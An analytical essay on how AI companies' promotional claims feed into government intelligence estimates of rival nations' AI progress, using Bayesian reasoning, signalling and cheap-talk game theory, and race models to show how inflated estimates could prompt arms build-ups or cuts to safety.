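# Commercial AI Hype as Noise in National Intelligence Estimates

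## Why company claims enter estimates of a rival's AI progress

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) announce models, publish test scores, brief investors and predict what their systems will soon do. Much of this serves to raise money, win customers, attract staff or influence policy, and the inflated part is called hype. Foreign governments read the same claims. Because private firms hold the most advanced AI, a government trying to judge a rival nation's progress often has little other information, and it can end up treating marketing claims as evidence.

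### What an intelligence estimate is

An intelligence estimate is a government's judgement, under uncertainty, of what another state can do or will soon be able to do. American estimates have the fullest public description. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* calls the National Intelligence Estimate the most formal kind. It looks forward and may set out more than one outcome. The National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), produces these estimates after consulting every agency in the intelligence community, of which the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* counts 16. Robert Suettinger, a former intelligence officer quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates*, wrote that on large or complex topics the drafters "necessarily have to delve into a realm of speculation".

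Few steps separate an estimate from a policy decision. According to ODNI's *What We Do*, the National Intelligence Council gives senior policymakers the intelligence agencies' coordinated view. It also prepares intelligence chiefs for the Principals and Deputies Committees of the National Security Council, where cabinet members and their deputies work through options for the president. An estimate determines much of what these officials believe about a rival, though it doesn't decide policy.

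National Intelligence Estimates are limited to foreign developments. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes them from net assessments, which compare American and foreign capabilities directly. But most public statements about AI rivalry are comparisons, such as claims that China is a certain number of months behind or has caught up. These comparisons require knowing where American firms stand too, and the main public source for that, apart from whatever government testers find, is the firms themselves.

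### Missiles and models

Intelligence analysts borrow the terms "signal" and "noise" from radio engineering. Signal is information that distinguishes the true state of affairs from the alternatives, and noise is information that looks relevant but does not. Analysts get a fair amount of signal about missiles because satellites photograph silos and launchers, and radar tracks test flights. ODNI's public *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) can therefore estimate that more than 3,000 missiles threaten the American homeland now and that more than 16,000 will by 2035. The second number is a projection and may prove wrong, but everyone knows what a missile is, and later photographs will correct the count.

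Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". They add that assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often inaccurate, so two governments may reach different conclusions about the balance of power between them. A model is a very large file of numbers, but satellites can photograph the data centre that houses it and chip sales leave a paper trail, so an analyst can roughly estimate a country's computing power. Such estimates have already misled people. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), JPMorganChase's study of US–China competition, argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this with its R1 model in January 2025. R1 revealed a far narrower gap than many had expected, which tracking hardware, where the United States clearly led, had not captured.

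AI is easier to assess than a missile in one respect. Once a firm releases a model, a foreign analyst who can get access to it can try it, and if the firm publishes the model's weights (the numbers that define it), the analyst can run it on their own machines. Company claims therefore matter most for what outsiders cannot test: unreleased models, internal use, training costs and plans. Carlos Perez, a director at the security firm TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief, a publication for national-security readers, that some Chinese models are not public and that the true gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

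JPMorganChase also holds that neither government, nor the companies in either country, has an incentive to disclose progress or constraints. Companies still make many announcements, but they publish what sells and hold back what a competitor could copy or a customer might worry about, so the public record is large and one-sided.

### Whom the companies are talking to

An AI company is what analysts call an interested source, because it gains if people believe its claims, whether or not they are true. It usually aims those claims at people in its own country.

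Investors are the first audience for AI companies' claims, given the sums involved. JPMorganChase cites an estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, and observes that the productivity gains that would justify the spending have not yet shown up across the economy. Investors therefore need a reason to keep waiting. Customers, including the defence ministry, need a reason to buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) describes the competition to sell AI to the US Department of Defense as still in its "Wild West" days. Recruits want to work at the company with the best model. Companies make a different case to regulators and legislators. JPMorganChase reports that leading firms have argued in Washington that export and investment restrictions cut into the revenue they need to stay at the frontier.

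AI companies don't aim their claims at foreign governments, but those governments hear them too. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, as serious risks to his country's critical infrastructure, according to Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر* ("China's intelligence chief warns").

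A company's home government may not mind if it boasts about its AI progress. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a paper from INSS at the US National Defense University, describes AI leadership as an "external signaling mechanism" and treats American prominence in AI as a reference point for allies and for military capability against adversaries. On that view, a firm's claim to its shareholders also helps the state a little, provided foreign audiences believe it.

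### The path of one claim

When DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026, it claimed big improvements in knowledge, reasoning and "agentic" capability, meaning the ability to plan and carry out a series of steps with little human guidance. According to The Cipher Brief, DeepSeek also acknowledged in the release that it trailed the best American systems by roughly three to six months. Even this admission came from an interested source, since a firm that sells cheap models benefits if buyers think it is only a few months behind. The research group Epoch AI put the gap closer to seven months.

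Press coverage treats a company's product as a sign of its country's progress. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) discusses V4 alongside releases from other Chinese firms, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Under its headline about China, the article combines independent evidence, such as a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with the firms' own claims, such as Alibaba's statement that its newest model was the most powerful in its series.

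The claim then reaches people who advise governments. The Cipher Brief gave both DeepSeek's range and Epoch's estimate of seven months, which is good practice. But the passage is headed "The three-month problem", and Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official quoted later in the article, speaks of "a three-month gap". Both phrases use only the low end of DeepSeek's range and leave out Epoch's estimate.

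Staff at an embassy or open-source unit, who work from public material, then condense a stack of such articles into a paragraph for the capital. That leaves little room to say who made each claim first. Sources get lost in public documents in the same way. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* describes a hearing at which Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, said that China's frontier capabilities "are generally considered to be about seven months behind America's". The figure matches Epoch's, but "generally considered" gives a legislator no way to tell whether it came from there. On the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, a JPMorganChase report cites a secondhand source, an article by Gordon Goldstein for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bank had tested the model itself, but a footnote explains that the report leaves out anything it learned from doing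 so.

An analyst drafting an estimate may now have the company's release, two or three articles, a transcript from Congress, an embassy summary and a bank's study. If these all trace back to one press release and one research group, they are circular reporting, meaning reports that seem independent but share an origin. No public document shows claims about V4 going through these last steps. Governments keep their cables and drafts secret, so the end of the path is an inference from the visible part.

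### Four kinds of claim, two kinds of error

People use "hype" for claims that need different handling. A false claim credits a system with something it cannot do. The Council on Foreign Relations contributors describe something close to this, without naming a vendor, when they write that some companies have marketed language models as ready to replace human analysts immediately in sensitive intelligence work, even though the models still make things up.

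A selective claim is true but omits relevant facts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's measure in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by the time The Korea Times wrote about it in September. If Moonshot had kept quoting the July rank, the claim would have been accurate but would have misled foreign readers about the model's current standing.

A sincere forecast is harder to classify. An executive may tell investors that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely a system that matches people at most mental work) is a few years away, and believe it. The forecast helps the company even though the executive isn't lying, and no one can check it until the date arrives.

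Finally, some claims made for commercial gain are true. DeepSeek had a strong commercial incentive to promote R1, and the model was as good as the company claimed.

An overclaim credits a system with more than the evidence supports. False claims are overclaims, as are many selective claims and forecasts, but a well-supported claim is not, even if a company promotes it loudly for gain. Because the same motive can lie behind all of these claims, a source's stake in a claim is a reason for an analyst to check it more closely, but it is little evidence of whether the claim is an overclaim.

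An analyst can err by believing an inflated company claim or by dismissing a true one. Council on Foreign Relations contributors describe similar risks for a military choosing its own tools: a force that expects too much of AI grows overconfident or introduces weaknesses, and one that expects too little may give opponents a decisive advantage. When analysts estimate a rival's AI progress, believing too much leads to spending and alarm over a capability that does not exist, while believing too little means being surprised by one that does.

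Guarding against hype tends to raise the risk of dismissing real progress, and vice versa. If American analysts discounted every Chinese company's announcement by half, they would catch more exaggeration but miss the next advance like R1. In JPMorganChase's account of R1, the error was dismissiveness. Some people in the United States assumed that China could imitate but not innovate, which gave policymakers and companies "a false sense of security". This is one case, judged with hindsight, but it is a reason to be wary of treating suspicion as the safe default.

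### What the 2026 threat assessment contains

ODNI's Annual Threat Assessment is the closest public equivalent to an American intelligence estimate of foreign AI. It resembles a National Intelligence Estimate but is shorter and unclassified. The National Intelligence Council prepared the 2026 edition with the other intelligence agencies, using information available up to 14 March. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, presented it to senators on 18 March.

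ODNI calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and says the United States leads in AI innovation, including advanced chip design. It says this lead is driving other powers to build competing industries. It calls China "the most capable competitor" and says China aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. ODNI says China is driving adoption at scale, at home and abroad, with its large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and foreign partnerships. It also reports that AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts. AI had become a major subtheme of the report, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), though ODNI left out disinformation.

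The AI passage takes up about a page. It names no company or model and gives no test score or figure for the distance between the two countries. Elsewhere in the document, ODNI counts Russia's Arctic icebreakers (42) and gives a range for the membership of al-Qa'ida (15,000 to 28,000), even though the group is secretive. Other passages hedge with "probably" and "almost certainly", but the AI passage uses neither phrase and states China's ranking without qualification. Perhaps ODNI distrusts the public figures, or has better ones that it will not publish. The council does offer policymakers more "in a classified setting".

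Gabbard (2026) went slightly further in her written statement to the senators, which includes the line "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S." The assessment's AI passage has no equivalent, and she attached no probability to the line, which may be a slip for "does not". She also gave an example of AI in crime: in August 2025, hackers used an AI tool to extort data from government, health and emergency services and from religious institutions. She did not name the tool or say where the account came from, so a reader cannot tell whether the source was investigators, the victims or the company whose tool the hackers used.

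It is even harder to tell how classified estimates treat company claims. Agencies have standards for rating sources, but outsiders cannot see how analysts apply them to a press release. According to ODNI's *Who We Are*, most of the National Intelligence Council's work is classified, and its officers consult private-sector experts, so they can also hear a company's view in conversation, which leaves no public trace. Estimates of China's AI may rely heavily on Chinese firms' announcements, discount them steeply, or ignore them, and the published record is consistent with all three.

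In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor as intelligence director, to lead a new federal task force on AI, as ABC News reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The job has him leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). The official responsible for American estimates of foreign AI now also helps shape policy towards the American companies that make the claims.

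## What a claim from an interested party is worth in theory

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a company in a rival country has built a model with capability X, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Based on other evidence, the analyst puts the chance at 10%. Then the company's chief executive tells investors that its model has capability X. The executive gains if investors believe the claim, but it might still be true. How much should the analyst change the estimate?

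Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives an exact answer. It is easiest to use with odds. A chance of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The analyst multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if X is real than if it isn't:

*odds after the claim = odds before the claim × (probability of the claim if X is real ÷ probability of the claim if X is not real)*

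### One announcement, several estimates

Assume that a company with X would announce it with probability 0.9, since a few would keep quiet, and that a company without X would announce it anyway with probability 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. An announcement therefore raises the odds that the company has X from 1:9 to 1.5:9, or from a 10% chance to about 14%.

Counting companies gives the same result. Of 1,000 companies in this position, 100 have X and 90 of those announce it. The other 900 lack X, and 540 of them announce it too. That makes 630 announcements, of which 90 are true, or one in seven.

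A colleague starts from the same 10% but thinks a company without X would announce it with probability only 0.1. For the colleague, the likelihood ratio is 9, the odds become even, and the estimate rises to 50%. The two analysts heard the same claim and disagree only about how often a company like this one would make it falsely.

Now suppose the analyst's file holds five reports that all trace back to this announcement, a case of circular reporting. An analyst who counts them as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, a factor of about 7.6, and arrives at 46%. The right figure is still 14%, so a government that would act on a 40% chance would be acting on one press release because of the miscount. Newspapers will repeat the announcement whether or not X is real, so each repeat has a likelihood ratio of 1. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls this kind of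 signal neutral because it leaves beliefs unchanged.

A test by someone outside the company is much stronger evidence than the announcement. Suppose a model with X passes with probability 0.9, and a model without X passes, by luck or through a flaw in the test, with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is then 18, and a pass raises the analyst's estimate from 14% to 75%. A failure would lower it to below 2%. The announcement contributes little to the 75%, since an analyst who had never heard it would reach 67% after the same pass. The test does not correct the miscount, and a pass would raise an estimate wrongly set at 46% to 94%.

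### Why a fixed markdown fails

Companies exaggerate, but discounting all their claims by the same amount can make an estimate too high or too low. An agency that discounted every company claim by half would put the probability of X at 50%. With a starting estimate of 10%, that is correct for a company that would make the claim falsely with probability 0.1. For a company that would make it falsely with probability 0.6, the correct figure is 14%, so the agency's estimate is much too high. Suppose instead that customers will be able to try X on the day of the announcement, so that only one in a hundred companies without X would claim it. The likelihood ratio is then 90 and the correct figure is 91%, so the agency's estimate is much too low.

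The effect of a claim also depends on the starting estimate. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises an estimate of 10% to about 14% and an estimate of 50% to 60%, and no single discount on the claim would produce both results.

Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that when a claim is a matter of degree and listeners always subtract a fixed amount, a speaker who knows this can add the same amount to the claim. The markdown then has no effect on exaggerators and penalises any company that reports its results accurately.

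So the analyst needs to estimate the false-announcement probability for this speaker, audience and sort of claim. Bayes' rule doesn't supply that number. Economists and political scientists have modeled when people tell the truth to listeners whose interests differ from theirs, and those models at least identify what raises or lowers the probability.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and faces no penalty if it is false. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin's test is whether the speaker wants the listener to believe the statement if, and only if, it is true. They imagine a firm with a demanding job and an easy one to fill, and an applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will describe her ability truthfully and the firm can believe her. If the demanding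 job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the firm learns nothing from her claim.

If chief executives want a higher share price regardless of what their models can do, companies without capability X would announce it just as often as companies with it. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the announcement would be no evidence that a company has X.

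Most executives are probably somewhere in between. They want investors to think slightly better of the model than it deserves, but not much better, because customers will soon be using it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse this case. They assume one speaker who knows the truth and one listener who acts on what the speaker says. The speaker prefers a somewhat different action from the one the listener prefers, and the listener knows this. In their result, the possible truths divide into bands, and the speaker in effect only ever reveals which band the truth lies in.

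A simple version shows why. Capability is a number from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. Investors want an accurate estimate, the executive wants their estimate to be 10 points above the truth, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between investors' estimate and the one that side wants. Investors can't rely on exact claims, because if they did, an executive with a model at 30 would say 40. Suppose instead that executives say only "strong" for anything above 30 and "modest" for anything below. Investors who hear "strong" assume 65, the middle of that band, and investors who hear "modest" assume 15. An executive whose model is at 25 wants investors to believe 35. Saying "strong" would put investors' estimate 30 points above that and saying "modest" puts it 20 points below, so the executive truthfully says "modest".

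The bands get finer as the motive to exaggerate shrinks. If the executive wants investors only 2 points above the truth, five bands can hold: 0 to 4, 4 to 16, 16 to 36, 36 to 64 and 64 to 100. At 25 points or more, no band survives and the talk conveys nothing. Crawford and Sobel prove the general point that the listener does better, on average, as the two sides' preferences grow more alike. (Their existence theorem has held up, although Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof and corrected it.)

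A foreign analyst reading the transcript of an investor call can draw the same inference as the investors if the analyst knows roughly how much the executive wants to exaggerate. That motive changes over time, and is presumably stronger while a company is raising money than just after it has finished. The widening bands also suggest that when the bias is upward, an admission of weakness narrows the estimate more than a boast does. DeepSeek's remark that V4 trailed the best American systems looks like such an admission. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap was only slightly wider, which is about what a small upward bias would produce.

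Farrell and Rabin note that it is always consistent with everyone's interests for listeners to ignore cheap talk and for speakers therefore to babble. They think this is implausible when the two sides share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie, but the mathematics does not rule it out. They also observe that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, a claim that laboratory experiments can test.

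### Speaking to investors while foreign analysts listen

The investor call has more than one audience, and an extra audience can make a speaker more honest or less. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyzes the simplest case. Either X is real or it isn't, and each audience chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the truth. The speaker's payoff is the sum of the effects of both audiences' actions. The speaker's words don't directly affect anyone's payoff, nobody can verify them, and the model leaves out reputation.

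A speaker's credibility depends on their stake in the truth, meaning how much better off they are when an audience believes the truth than when it believes the opposite. A speaker with a negative stake is tempted to lie. In private, a speaker is credible to an audience if the stake is not negative in either state of the world. When the speaker addresses two audiences together in public, the stakes add, so the speaker is credible if the sum is not negative in either state, even if the stake with one audience is.

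Farrell and Gibbons describe a firm whose public statements reach both the capital market and a rival considering entering its business. The firm would always like to discourage the rival, so the rival would have no reason to believe a statement made to it alone. The rival can learn from the firm's public statements if the capital market matters more to the firm, but if the rival matters more, investors have no reason to believe those statements either.

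The same arithmetic works when a chief executive's claim about X reaches both investors and a foreign government. The numbers in the table are invented. In each pair, the first number applies if X is real and the second if it isn't.

| Situation | Stake with investors | Stake with foreign government | Sum | Is the public claim credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors are easy to fool; the foreign reaction is mild | +5, −3 | −1, +1 | +4, −2 | No |
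| Investors are easy to fool; the foreign reaction is severe | +5, −3 | −4, +4 | +1, +1 | Yes |
| Investors punish false claims; the foreign reaction is mild | +5, +1 | −1, +1 | +4, +2 | Yes |
| Investors punish false claims; the company gains from alarm abroad | +5, +1 | +2, −2 | +7, −1 | No |

When the foreign reaction is severe, a company that claims X may lose its market in that country or attract the government's spies, even if X doesn't exist. A company without X is therefore reluctant to claim it, while a company with X accepts the harm because the investors' money is worth more. Both audiences can trust the public statement, although neither could trust the executive in a private meeting. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

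Trager makes a similar argument about governments in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*. A purely verbal threat can still be informative, because states know how dangerous it is to change a rival's view of their intentions and threaten only when they are resolved enough to accept that danger. This works only if the speaker recognizes the danger. Chief executives talk mainly to people at home and may hardly think about foreign ministries, in which case only investors could deter them from exaggerating.

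Alarm abroad might even help a company, for instance if its own government gives contracts to the firms that rival states fear most. An executive who would be honest with investors in private then has a reason to exaggerate in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and it would make the company's public statements, which are the ones a foreign analyst can see, less reliable than its private ones.

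An executive may also prefer to be vague. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. If the boss names the winner, the loser leaves, but if the boss reveals nothing, both may stay and hope. Now suppose investors are hopeful enough about X to fund the company without further news, while a foreign government is doubtful enough to do nothing. By staying vague, an executive facing the severe foreign reaction can then get the funding and avoid the reaction. With X, the payoff is 5 from vagueness and 1 from candour, and without X it is 4 and 1. Honest disclosure would be credible here, but the executive does better with a vague phrase such as "approaching X".

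Farrell and Gibbons prove that, with only two states and two actions, a speaker who would be honest with each audience separately would also be honest with both together. But McLean's (2008) master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gives the speaker three possible types and finds cases in which the speaker can communicate credibly in private but not in public. AI capability comes in many degrees, so an analyst shouldn't rely heavily on the two-state result.

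### Claims that outsiders can check

The assumption that nobody can verify a statement fits only some company claims. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into cheap talk and verifiable disclosure, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom started the work on verifiable disclosure with separate papers in 1981.

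Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a single seller who knows the quality of the goods and buyers who don't. Buyers can check any statement afterwards for free. His example is a box that could hold from 0 to 100 apples. A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. A seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Buyers assume the worst that is consistent with what the seller has said, so the seller's best policy is to disclose everything.

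Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but cannot falsify them. Buyers treat whatever is missing as bad news. In his main version, they can tell when something is missing, which he acknowledges is a strong assumption.

When an executive addresses investors, this theory covers claims such as a score on a public benchmark, which outsiders can rerun once they have the model. If there is an easy test for X, every company that can pass has a motive to publish its result, so a company that claims X without publishing one gives outsiders reason to doubt the claim. If the company would publish any pass it got, the absence of a result is as informative as watching the model fail, and the analyst's estimate drops from 14% to below 2%.

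Silence is weaker evidence if the company has other reasons for it. If a company hides half its passes to avoid tipping off competitors, silence lowers the estimate only to about 9%. Similarly, in some outcomes of Trager's model, the most resolved states decline to reveal their resolve, and war can follow. A rival's silence about a militarily useful capability, or a silence its government has ordered, is therefore much weaker evidence than silence about a consumer product.

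Selective publication also weakens the evidence. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of a salesman's many observations. The salesman reports the best ones, so the buyer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. In the worked example, the company might run the test for X itself, try 20 variants and publish if any attempt succeeds. A model without X that passes each variant by luck with probability 0.05 gets at least one pass about 64% of the time if the attempts are independent. A model with X is almost certain to get one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.6, and the published pass raises the probability that the model has X from 14% to 21%, whereas a single pass on an outsider's test raised it to 75%. The company's test result is hardly stronger evidence than its announcement, but an analyst can't see this without knowing how many attempts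 the company made.

Other claims can't be tested because their terms are undefined. Grossman's example is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" without anyone having defined "best". Claims to have the most powerful model, or to be close to AGI, have the same defect. Listeners have no agreed scale on which to infer the worst, so to the analyst these claims are cheap talk.

Grossman also shows that a warranty can replace disclosure when quality is too hard to describe. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily see whether it breaks down, so a seller who won't offer a full warranty against breakdown reveals doubts about the car. By the same reasoning, an analyst could learn something from an AI company's customer contracts, particularly whether they provide refunds when the model fails at the advertised task.

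### Signals that cost something

A company can also back its words with an expensive act. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains when the expense is convincing. In its model, employers can't observe how productive applicants are, but they can see their education. Workers have a productivity of either 1 or 2, and education doesn't change it. Counting effort as well as money, a unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive one half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain number of units and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is between 1 and 2 units, meeting it costs the less productive workers more than the extra pay, so they get no education, while the more productive workers gain by meeting it, and employers can tell the two groups apart perfectly.

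The sorting depends on the difference in cost between the groups. If education cost everyone the same, Spence notes, everyone would buy the same amount and employers would learn nothing from it. This undercuts the common inference that an AI company spending tens of billions of dollars must have something. A data centre costs about the same to build whether or not the company has X, and investors who believe the claim will help pay for it. The spending shows that the company will have a lot of computing power and that somebody believes the claim, but it doesn't distinguish a company with X from one without it.

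Giving outsiders the model separates companies that have the claimed capability from those that don't. A company that has it mainly risks that competitors may copy it, while a company that lacks it would expose its own claim within days. Spence borrows the political scientist Robert Jervis's distinction between signals, which the sender can manipulate, and indices, which the sender can't. A model's performance when outsiders test it is close to an index, although the company still chooses which model to hand over.

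Reputation can partly substitute for a costly signal in making a claim credible. Spence models job applicants, who enter the market too rarely to care about a reputation for honesty, whereas large AI companies face the same investors every quarter. Grossman deliberately leaves out long-term relationships to give his seller the strongest reason to conceal. Executives may therefore be more careful than these models imply, if anyone keeps a record of what they said.

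Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) applies costly signals to governments. It distinguishes sinking costs, where a leader bears the cost up front (by mobilising troops, for example), from tying hands, where a leader makes a public commitment and voters or other domestic audiences punish him if he breaks it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more types, instalment costs and reducible costs. In its experiments, all four types improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

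An executive who promises investors X by a certain date is tying hands in Fearon's sense. If missing the date would lower the share price or lead the board to replace the executive, a false promise is risky, and a foreign analyst can give the promise some weight. If investors would accept a new date, the promise is cheap talk. Fearon calls it a puzzle that his model's logic against bluffing doesn't hold in every real case. An analyst can judge whether it holds for a given company by checking what happened to the executive after the last missed date.

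## How an inflated estimate could lead a rival to race or to attack

An inflated estimate does harm only if it changes what a government does. A government that believes a rival is close to a particular AI capability might spend more on its own AI, loosen the safety rules on its own companies, stop selling the rival chips, sabotage the rival's laboratories or, in the extreme, go to war. Each response has drawbacks, and the government has to weigh them against the chance that the estimate is correct.

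### The point at which a government acts

Suppose a government loses 20 by responding and 100 if X catches it unprepared. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the probability that X is real, so responding is better whenever that probability is above 20%. The two analysts in the previous section arrived at 14% and 50% from the same announcement. A government relying on the first estimate would wait, because its expected loss from waiting is only 14, but one relying on the second would respond, because that loss is 50.

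A more expensive response needs a higher estimate to justify it. The prices in this table are invented, and the arithmetic assumes each response would prevent the whole loss of 100.

| Response | Price | Worth doing above | At 14% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban chip sales to the rival | 5 | 5% | Act | Act |
| Crash programme to match the rival | 20 | 20% | Wait | Act |
| Covert sabotage | 40 | 40% | Wait | Act |
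| Open attack | 90 | 90% | Wait | Wait |

The announcement changes the government's decision only in the two middle rows. The government would have banned chip sales even at its starting estimate of 10%, and an estimate of 50% still doesn't justify an attack. A response that prevents only half the loss has twice the threshold, so a crash programme with that limited effect would need an estimate above 40%.

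When being caught unprepared is much worse than wasting money, a government can reasonably act on a claim it thinks is false. If it gives the claim a 25% chance of being true, it should still prepare when doing so would prevent a loss more than four times as large as the cost. An analyst who reports only that an announcement is "probably hype" has not told the policymaker enough to decide whether to act.

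### Build-ups and spirals

The table leaves out the rival's reaction, which may do the most harm. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two governments can drive each other to arm even if neither wants a conflict, a pattern scholars call the spiral model. A government arms because it is afraid. It knows its own motives are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too, so when the rival arms in reply, it takes the reply as proof of hostility and arms further.

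An exaggerated company claim could start a spiral between two governments that weren't racing. Country A's leading firm tells investors that it is months away from a new AI capability. Country B believes the firm and pays for many new data centres. Satellites photograph the construction, A's analysts correctly report that B is building fast, and A starts its own programme. Proving the original claim false would no longer stop either side, because each is now responding to what the other is actually building. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders judge uncertainty differently even within one government, and that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

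The atomic bomb is the best-known case of a build-up that began with an overestimate. American scientists feared that Germany would build one first, and that fear helped to start the Manhattan Project. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. The project continued after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, and the paper cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that it was still taking unnecessary risks.

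In 2024 an American advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but they think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which seems inconsistent with believing it is in an all-out race.

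### Cutting safety to stay ahead

A government that fears losing may also let its developers skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

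A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone, under three assumptions about what the teams know. Applying their formulas to two teams gives these probabilities of disaster:

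| Setting | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger in every row. In the first row, a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning. If it cuts safety by one point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, and the team values winning at most 1 more than losing. But the cut also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams take full precautions.

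When capabilities are public, the team in second place can see what it would take to win. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake only by setting its own safety below *s* minus the leader's lead. It compares its chance of success at that lower level with its expected payoff from losing, (1 − e) × *s*. The two are equal when *s* is the lead divided by e, so the leader cuts its safety to that level to keep the second team from trying. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster.

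In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know capabilities know them correctly, and a team that knows nothing still has the right odds. The model does not include inflated estimates, but its formula can be applied to them. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is 0.8 ahead, but its analysts believe a rival firm's claims and put the lead at 0.2. The leader cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster from 20% to 80%, although the rival was never close. The model's "curse of too much information" is therefore no argument for leaving hype uncorrected.

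Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. In their version, two states compete, and the one with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a lead improves a state's chances. If the states start level and one gains a lead of 0.2 by cutting safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% at a decisiveness of 1, and to 88% at a decisiveness of 10. Cutting safety is therefore more tempting in a decisive race, and in their model risk generally rises with decisiveness.

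Luck also affects whether public information is more dangerous than secrecy. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or find that they are close and cut safety to win. At the plotted settings, public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, secrecy is more dangerous, because a state that suspects it is behind takes risks it would avoid if it could see the true gap. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) gives another reason to prefer openness. In its model, firms would stop advancing a dangerous technology if their rivals stopped too, but when they can't monitor one another well, stopping becomes a war of attrition in which each waits for the others to quit.

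Hype can inflate a government's estimate of how decisive the race is, as well as its estimate of the gap between rivals. A chief executive who says AGI is two years away, and that whoever gets there first wins everything, is in effect claiming that the race is highly decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may raise risk for this reason. Their example was the excitement over large language models in 2023, when they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Experts' estimates have since shortened a good deal, which weakens the example but not the mechanism. They also suggest that a state that thinks progress is slow might cut corners merely because it believes its rival thinks otherwise, so hype could push a government into racing even if that government doesn't believe it.

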